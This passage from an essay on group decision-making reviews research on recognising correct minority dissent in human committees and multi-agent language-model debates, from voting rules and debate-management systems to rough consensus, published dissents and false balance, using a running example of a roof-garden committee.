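The judge could partly tell correct dissent from error. It sided with 40% of the correct lone agents and 18% of the mistaken ones, a ratio of about two to one, but it needed three to one to break even. Minority Sentinel reversed the vote for 22% of the correct lone agents and under 2% of the mistaken ones, a ratio of about 13 to one, but it acted rarely and left 136 correct dissenters outvoted. The judge's net loss also depends on how the paper counts bad reversals. If both sides were wrong in at least 24 of the 94, the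 judge did no harm overall.

Minority Sentinel did best where arguments are easiest to check. On school mathematics problems, it made 11 reversals, all correct, and rescued over two thirds of the correct dissenters. It rescued three of the 54 correct dissenters on the common-sense test where the largest share of splits had a correct dissenter.

In six of the nine wrong reversals, the lone agent had behaved much like a correct dissenter, for instance by sticking to its answer or introducing arguments that looked independent. Persistence alone is a poor sign of correctness, since Wu and colleagues found that agents in a minority also tend to keep their first answer when it is wrong.

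The gain of 1.7 points is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same predictions they used to report the results. With one threshold for all six tests, the best possible gain was 1.1 points. The system also uses only the dissent that remains after two rounds of debate, when many correct agents may already have given up their answers.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

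*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that needs no record of a debate and no past cases to learn from. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to realise that most others don't. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, give a version with numbers. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% to say yes, while the 20% who say no expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is

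0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

Only 80% said yes, fewer than people had predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule chooses it. The rule can also choose the majority answer. Most people correctly say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and the rule chooses "yes" there because it got more votes than people had predicted.

To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two worlds: one where Philadelphia is the capital and perhaps 90% of people say yes, and the real one, where it isn't and 60% do. People have a rough idea of both numbers but don't know which world they live in, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share, 60%, is lower than they predicted. The researchers prove that, with enough people who reason like this, the rule always finds the answer that the group's evidence best supports.

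They also prove that confidence can't replace the predictions. In their example, two thirds of people answer yes to each of two questions, with 67% confidence, and the rest answer no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. The votes and the confidence are identical for both questions, so no formula that uses only those can get both right.

In their experiments, which covered 490 items, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split, which limited how much the rule could improve on the majority. The researchers also asked art professionals to price paintings. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of them did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that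 expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts that shared knowledge once per voter. The rule in effect accepted a high price if about a quarter of the professionals voted for one.

In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) asked 720 people to rank places, films or artworks. Even simple predictions, such as which item most others would put first, helped the surprisingly popular method beat ordinary voting, so people do not have to predict exact percentages.

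The rule fails if nobody knows the answer, or if the people who know it don't realise that others lack their knowledge. A voter can also manipulate it by predicting few votes for the answer she wants to win.

The rule is also unsafe in a small group. Suppose the roof committee votes on whether the roof is strong enough. Joan says no and expects the other four to say yes, while they expect everyone to say yes. "No" gets 20% of the votes against an average prediction of 4%, so the rule selects Joan's answer. It would also select her answer if she had misread the quotation. In a group of five, a lone dissenter wins whenever the average prediction for dissent is below 20%. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) had to adapt the rule for a panel of three models and treats the results as exploratory for this reason.

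### The rule with language models as voters

Language models seem to make the Philadelphia mistake as well. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 fairly small models and found that they tended to choose well-known options over less well-known correct ones. The rule could correct this if some models both gave the right answer and predicted that the others would miss it.

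Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for such a minority among five open models. Each model answered every question 25 times and predicted what percentage of language models would say yes. No method of combining the answers, including the surprisingly popular rule, consistently beat taking a single answer. On 35 expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, but on the other question sets it did about as well as guessing. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at judging which answers were right.

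In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and related rules were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but their calibration errors were 21% to 32% smaller, so they better indicated how far to trust each decision.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) make a more theoretical argument against the rule in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They prove that if the models err independently and none does worse than guessing, majority voting gives the right answer, on average, at least as large a lead as the rule does. They suggest that strong models have less of the shared bias that the rule corrects in people. However, they calculated the predictions from how often the models' answers coincided over a whole set of questions. Such predictions can't show that a model has recognised a particular question as a trap,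 and the rule depends on that recognition in the Philadelphia example.

### Confidence and expertise

A model's confidence is little better than a person's as a sign of whether its dissent is correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence rose nearly as much when it expected more others to agree as when it was right. Giving confident answers more weight could therefore strengthen a popular mistake.

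Expertise is a better signal. Ai and colleagues simulated four voters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on questions with two options. Majority voting was right 85% of the time. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, as in the earlier calculation for Joan, raised this to 91%. The best voter alone was right 90% of the time, so following that voter would have given five of the six percentage points gained.

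The researchers had no answer key when they set weights for four real models, so they estimated each model's accuracy from how its answers agreed with the others'. The weights raised accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.5 points on three datasets, but on one of these, a broad test of knowledge, the best model did better alone than any combination. Estimating accuracy from agreement is a poor way to find an expert whom the group regularly and wrongly outvotes, because her disagreements lower her estimated accuracy.

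Questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they measure general ability. Joan may be no better at judging contractors than her neighbours, but she is more reliable on this question because she read the quotation. The committee would learn more by asking who has read it than by looking at her past votes.

A group that knows who its best member is may not need a rule for overturning votes. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tested such a rule on competition mathematics, with a stronger model overruling a weaker one. If at least five of the stronger model's eight answers agreed on a different result, that result replaced the weaker model's majority answer. This raised the weaker model's accuracy by 14 points, to about 84%, but always using the most common of the stronger model's eight answers did just as well.

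### Comparing the arguments

The judge in the *Minority Sentinel* study had to assess a whole debate at once. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tried a narrower comparison. Their program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges the steps that match, which produces a tree with a fork wherever agents part ways. At each fork, a model reads the shared steps and the next few on each branch, and chooses the branch with the better support. The researchers trained this model on cases where sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority was right, so that it couldn't succeed by counting supporters. On school mathematics problems, the methods found the right answer this often:

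| Method | When the majority was right | When only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges the full arguments | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| A model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| A model compares the arguments at each fork | 97.3% | 65.4% |

Comparing arguments only at the points where they diverge replaces fewer than 3% of the majority's right answers with wrong ones. This method is therefore more accurate than voting as long as there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. Judging the full arguments is more accurate than voting only if correct minorities outnumber correct majorities by about three to two. Over four tests, comparing only the points of divergence raised accuracy by an average of about three percentage points over voting. The strongest model tested already got over 92% of the mathematics problems right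 by voting, and the comparison improved that by less than one point.

Support from outside the group can also identify a correct minority answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model produced 12 answers to each problem, and one was selected based on agreement among different models. On the benchmark with the largest gain, this method was 56.7% accurate, compared with 36.7% for using the model's most common answer.

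This seems to contradict Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' finding that polling fails, but they used yes-or-no questions, on which everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. In competition mathematics, there can be many different wrong answers, so two models that make different mistakes will rarely agree by accident. Agreement is better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong and the members don't make the same errors.

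### Running the code

An outside check can add information that the members' opinions don't contain. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* also tested this on its 150 mathematics problems. Three models each answered every problem 16 times, and the researchers replaced the most common answer only if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. When the same model simply reasoned through the problem again, enough attempts almost never agreed on a different answer. When the model instead wrote programs to calculate the answer and the researchers ran them, requiring six of the eight to agree corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong.

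Running the programs seems to matter. In a separate test, one model predicted what its programs would print without running them, and this overturned no votes. Running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, although the reversals involved only five different questions. A program can also run without errors but solve the wrong problem. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time, so most of these cases contained no correct dissent.

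A reliable check also makes weak signals more useful. In the *Minority Sentinel* study, GPT-4o made too many errors to be trusted to reverse votes, but the 164 splits it marked for reversal included 70 of the 175 correct dissenters. Someone with time to check only some of the 686 splits could start with those 164. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the polling study, similarly suggests treating agreement among models as a warning that a question needs checking, rather than as proof of the answer.

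### When nobody can check the answer

A group often has to settle on a forecast, diagnosis or verdict before anyone can check whether it is right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models 100 questions about events that happened after the models were trained, and every method they tried for combining the answers did about as well as tossing a coin.

Expertise remains the most useful sign of correct dissent on such questions, because people can measure it on similar cases that have since been settled. A hospital, for example, can compare a doctor's earlier diagnoses with later test results. Minority Sentinel also needs settled cases to learn from, and He and colleagues have not shown that its training on test questions would carry over to diagnoses or forecasts.

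New evidence can partly help a group tell correct dissent from error. If a dissenter supports a forecast with a new fact, the group can often check that fact, even though it can't check the forecast in advance. The dissenter's confidence is a much weaker sign, since a mistaken dissenter can be just as sure as a correct one.

The surprisingly popular rule still works in principle, and Prelec and colleagues recommend it for disputes about history and law that nobody can settle. It requires a large group in which some people have better evidence and realise that others lack it. The experiments on capitals and paintings give some reason to expect this of people, but tests so far give little reason to expect it of language models.

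None of these signals can show that a dissenter is right about a question of value. *Surprising Popularity*, a blog post about the rule, notes that one could apply it to almost any topic, even the morality of abortion. But on such a question, a surprisingly popular answer may show only that more people hold a view than others had assumed. If the residents expected 10% of them to share Piet's wish to help neighbours in arrears first, and 40% do, the committee should know about it. That would tell the committee how widely people share his priorities, but not whether he is right.

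## Ways of keeping dissent in a decision and in its written result

A group can make sure that an objector speaks, gets an answer and has her objection recorded, even if it cannot yet tell whether she is right. These are separate tasks, so the group may need more than one method.

### Writing answers down first

The easiest precaution is to have members write down their answers and reasons before anyone speaks. This takes a few minutes and records disagreements that may soon disappear, as they did among Shu's code judges.

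Mojzisch's *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* reports experiments in which people who learned the others' preferences at the start were less likely to solve a hidden profile. So the chair of the roof committee should probably open the meeting by reading out the facts and worries that people wrote down, without names or votes, and wait until later to announce that four members are in favour and one is against. HiddenBench's "exchange, then decide" procedure has a similar order.

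The form should ask for relevant facts as well as objections, because in a hidden profile the members may have no objections to write down.

### Real and assigned dissenters

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the leading option whether or not she agrees with it. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people, but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In the versions with dissent, the third argued for a high amount, supposedly either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both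 versions.

Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, went on to compare the number and quality of solutions people produced. The researchers varied whether people knew the advocate's real opinion, and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. A sincere dissenter worked better than all three kinds of advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that it is hard to argue properly with someone who is pretending.

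These experiments measured people's thinking, not whether a group reached the right decision. Assigned dissent may still be better than none. Reviews from the 1990s concluded that it improves group decisions, although the benefit may come from the structure it gives a discussion. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared assigned dissent with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two opposing plans. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate stated better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

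Joan already sincerely disagrees, so the roof committee would do better to give her ten minutes than to ask the treasurer to act as a dissenter.

### Groups that start out divided

If sincere dissent makes people think harder, it should help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested this by asking groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of this information, which made the best candidate look worse than the rest.

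The students first chose a candidate alone. The researchers then put together groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and told them that each member had some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best. The results were:

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
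| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for unanimous groups. Members of one unanimous group mentioned no facts and only told one another which candidate they preferred. Having a single dissenter helped a group as much as being split three ways.

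The benefit of a dissenter is less certain when the dissenter is wrong. Only two of the unanimous groups succeeded, so two more successes would have doubled their rate to 14%. Students who picked the best candidate despite misleading evidence may also have been unusually good at the task. Still, the study is a better test than Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment, which found no benefit from disagreement. They tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, which only partly worked.

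An earlier experiment links these results with Nemeth's. Groups tend to choose information that supports what they already prefer. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), groups chose further information to read about a decision, and real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

### Language models as devil's advocates

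A language model can play devil's advocate without straining relationships between colleagues. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave groups of people an AI system's recommendation and had a language model argue against either the recommendation or the group's majority. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) examined the same remedy for models and reports that they conformed less when one extra participant gave a different answer, even though that answer was also wrong.

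Later experiments tested whether an artificial dissenter makes it easier for a person to dissent. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested counterarguments written by a language model in groups whose members had unequal power. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, compared such counterarguments with a system that also passed on a dissenter's own views. Each of their 24 groups had three "seniors", whose instructions favoured a cautious choice, and one "junior", whose instructions favoured a bold one. The seniors decided whether the junior would get a bonus.

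The model posted a challenge to the group's view every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also message the model privately, and the model would reword the message and post it as its own. The seniors could not tell which posts came from the junior because the model also wrote its own counterarguments. This was meant to fix a problem with suggestion boxes in small groups, where an unusual opinion often reveals its author.

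Counterarguments alone raised the juniors' satisfaction with the outcome by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Relaying their messages had the opposite effect. The juniors' average rating of how safe they felt was 4.3 without the model, 4.1 with counterarguments and 3.2 with the relay. The seniors tended to dismiss what the model posted. One told the researchers, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." As a result, juniors whose messages the model relayed saw the group ignore their own arguments.

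Only 12 juniors used each version, they were playing assigned roles, and neither decision had a right answer, so the study can't show whether either system preserves correct dissent. It does suggest that an anonymous dissenter can lose the attention people give to a colleague. Joan's figures might get more attention if she presented them under her own name than if a chatbot presented them.

### Choosing which agents hear one another

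*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes DEAR, a program that manages debates between agents. After each round, DEAR measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. It then chooses which of the others' answers each agent will see next and how much randomness to allow in that agent's writing. Wu and colleagues trained DEAR on questions with known answers, rewarding it when the group ended up right, but it has no access to the correct answer during a real debate.

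In one example, three agents were asked how many loops a physics diagram contained. One correctly answered three, and the other two answered six. In the next round, DEAR hid the other agents' answers from the lone agent, so it rechecked its work by itself, while the other two could still read its argument. One of them changed its answer in that round and the other in the round after.

The table compares DEAR with ordinary debate among three copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B. It shows how often an agent that disagreed with the majority adopted the majority's answer in the next round:

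| Test | Gave up a right answer: ordinary debate | Gave up a right answer: DEAR | Corrected a wrong answer: ordinary debate | Corrected a wrong answer: DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| Harder mathematics | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| School science | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| Popular misconceptions | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

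Agents therefore kept more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones. Most of the prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested helped agents keep right answers only by making them worse at correcting wrong ones. But protecting correct minorities does little where they are rare. On school mathematics, final accuracy rose only from 93.5% to 94.0%, or two questions out of 400. On popular misconceptions, it rose from 68.8% to 80.8%.

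Training took less than five hours on one graphics card, and DEAR's debates used fewer words than ordinary ones. The larger obstacle is that a developer needs suitable training questions with known answers. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy on popular misconceptions was 83.5% after training on science questions but 76.0% after training on mathematics, against 72.0% for ordinary debate. For forecasts or policy advice, similar questions with known answers may be hard to find.

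### Answering an objection before outvoting it

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries to decide without votes. Its participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can gauge opinion. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014), Pete Resnick gives two reasons for avoiding votes. A design flaw can do harm even if few people have noticed it, and because anyone can join a working group, a vote could favor whichever company sends the most employees.

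According to Resnick, a chair can declare "rough consensus" once the group has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. To address an objection, the group must consider it seriously and be able to explain why the proposal should go ahead anyway. If five people have found a problem that nobody has answered, the group does not have rough consensus, even with a hundred others in favour. It might have rough consensus with only five in favour, if the hundred against raise only points that the group has already dealt with. Resnick also advises chairs to ask who cannot live with an option, and why, instead of asking who likes it best.

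Under this rule, a four-to-one vote would not settle the roof question. The reply that the contractor has built forty of these gardens does not address Joan's objection, because it does not establish how much the wet soil weighs. A data sheet giving the wet weight as 140 kilograms would address it, and the committee could then go ahead even if Joan remained unhappy. The committee would have to hear Piet's objection, but he could not veto the garden. The others could tell him that they had considered the needs of neighbours in arrears and still preferred the garden.

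The evidence for the rule comes from experience, not experiments, and is mixed. Resnick wrote partly because he thought the engineers had drifted towards voting and often let majorities win without considering the minority's concerns. The rule also gives the chair a lot of power to judge what counts as an answer, and a stubborn objector can take up much of the group's time. A group can limit this delay by reopening a point only if somebody has new evidence. Unlike the methods for overturning majorities, the rule only requires people to notice whether the objector has had an answer, not to estimate whether she is right.

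### Dissents in print

Courts have long published the views of outvoted judges. In 2007, the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Lilly Ledbetter had waited too long to sue over years of unequal pay. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that employees often cannot discover unequal pay in time, and called on Congress to change the law. Congress did so in 2009. Her dissent gave Congress reasoning it could use, though the new law does not prove that she was right, because the question was partly one of values.

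Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, found that American courts rarely cite dissents. They also found that majority opinions were longer in cases with a dissent, perhaps because the majority had to answer it. Publishing a dissent may therefore improve the reasoning behind a decision even when it doesn't change the result.

The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq shows that a printed dissent can have little effect. The estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in the text, finding no compelling case for a comprehensive programme. It agreed with Energy Department experts that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were poorly suited to enriching uranium, and it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious. After the invasion, inspectors found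 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. The bureau had been right to doubt the nuclear claim, though it shared the mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

Congress authorised the war within two weeks of receiving the estimate. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, the bureau's doubts about African uranium appeared about 60 pages away from the passage they concerned. An official later told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser had not read the whole document. A public version said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not reveal that these included the government's own experts on uranium enrichment. It also left out the bureau's wider doubt.

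The full text separated an objection from the claim it disputed, and the public version hid how much the dissenters knew, so the disagreement was easy to miss or underrate in both. A more prominent dissent still might not have changed the decision, since many politicians had other reasons for supporting the war.

### Statements for the least satisfied member

When a language model writes the result, developers can try to build in some protection for the minority. One preference-training method favours the worst-served group of raters. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies a similar idea to a group statement while the model is writing it.

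Blair and Larson prompt a separate copy of a language model with each member's opinion. Each copy gives a probability for every possible next word, and a high probability counts as approval. A search program compares many possible continuations and keeps those with the highest approval from whichever member approves least. Blair and Larson scored each finished statement by how improbable it was under the copy that gave it the lowest probability, so lower scores are better. Averaged over three questions, their best method scored 2.9, and the original Habermas Machine's statements scored 15.7.

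That comparison favours the new method, because the method searched for statements that do well on the same measure. The measure also correlated only fairly weakly with people's own ratings. In another test, GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on behalf of each member. The method that did best was to write 50 ordinary drafts and pick the one with the best score. The search did only slightly better than a version of the Habermas Machine.

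A bigger problem is that the statements can leave out what some members said. Two of five members said that we live in a golden age of democracy, but the search produced a statement beginning, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". In a test with 41 opinions about an American county, the best-scoring statement called for better housing, transport and mental health services, while one with a much worse score included specific proposals, such as traffic cameras and rights for tenants. A search for text that nobody finds surprising may favour the general over the specific, so it could drop Joan's objection, which is a specific number.

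Blair and Larson also consider choosing a statement by lottery, and prove a guarantee for it. With the right probabilities, no part of the group could do better by taking its share of the lottery and spending it on statements it prefers. For a single member of a group of five, this means that

Joan's average score ≥ 1/5 × her score for her favourite statement.

This would be fair to her if the draw were repeated many times, but the residents will read only one statement. Blair and Larson recommend treating the results as material for further discussion rather than as decisions.

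### Answers that cover several views

Another approach is Overton pluralism, in which a model's answer presents the range of views that people regard as reasonable instead of a single position. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to do this, using a reference list of views for each situation. The models earned a reward for the share of the list they covered, a smaller one for keeping their points distinct, and a little for following the required format.

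A trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.2 on the researchers' own test, compared with 39.2 for GPT-5.4 when it was instructed to give several views. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on an outside test. When the researchers removed the reward for distinct points, answers kept getting longer during training, because a model could cover more of the list by padding.

The result depends heavily on the list, because a correct objection that is missing from it gets no credit. A language model wrote the original views and people reviewed them, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these views may lean towards the values of majority groups.

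Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that coverage needs a second measure, validity, the share of a model's points that match views people support. If a model lists ten views and four of them match a reference list of five, its coverage is 80% but its validity is 40%. Validity penalises invented views, but a false view still counts as valid if people support it. Four of the five committee members support going by the dry weight of the soil, so an answer could score perfectly on both measures and still present a dangerous figure as one reasonable opinion among several.

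### The danger of false balance

The main objection to recording dissent is that it can make a settled question look open. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the relevant articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it, although climate scientists were far from evenly divided between the two.

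Stating how many people hold each view may not be enough to prevent this. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read one comment from each side were worse than those who saw only the counts at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided.

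Dissent included in a written result seems less likely to mislead readers if it comes with an explanation. *Neutralizing Misinformation through Inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) found that an article giving contrarians equal space lowered people's estimates of how much climate scientists agree. Warning people beforehand about how such articles mislead, or telling them how strong the agreement is, largely removed the effect.

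These studies are a good reason not to give every side equal space, but they don't support leaving objections out. Readers need to know how many people hold an objection, what those people know about the subject, and why the group rejected it. An objection that would reverse the decision if it were right belongs next to the decision, and the rest can go in an appendix. By that test, Joan's objection belongs in the first paragraph of the minutes, while a complaint about the colour of the benches can go in the appendix.

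### A short record for each objection

The following form is the author's own synthesis of this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It has four entries for each objection:

| | Joan | Piet |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Wet soil would weigh about 180 kilograms per square metre, and the roof can bear 150 | The money should go first to neighbours in arrears |
| Evidence | The quotation gives only the dry weight | The accounts show thirty households in arrears |
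| Reply | The contractor has built forty of these gardens | The other four considered this and still put the garden first |
| What would show it right | A wet weight above 150, from the supplier or an engineer | The accounts can confirm the number, but nothing can settle the priority |

The third entry applies Resnick's rule and clearly shows that nobody has yet answered Joan. The fourth lets the group stop arguing and telephone the supplier.

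The objector should write or at least approve the first two entries, because opponents and language models both tend to leave out important details. The record should also say how many members share the objection and whether they have separate grounds for it. In a group of agents, a program could draft the entries from the answers it stored before the debate.

The form for submitting objections has drawbacks. One persistent member could submit twenty objections, so the group should merge duplicates and may send back factual claims made without evidence. But if it is too strict about evidence, it will lose correct hunches. Recording names may frighten a junior member, while omitting them may make others take the objection less seriously. The form also cannot capture an objection nobody has thought of.

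A written record of dissent becomes more useful as outcomes become known. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman added his own appendix to the official report. He wrote that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA flew 110 more missions and lost one shuttle, a rate close to the engineers' estimate. A group that reviews its old records can see which objections turned out to be right and who raised them. It needs these settled cases to judge later dissenters.
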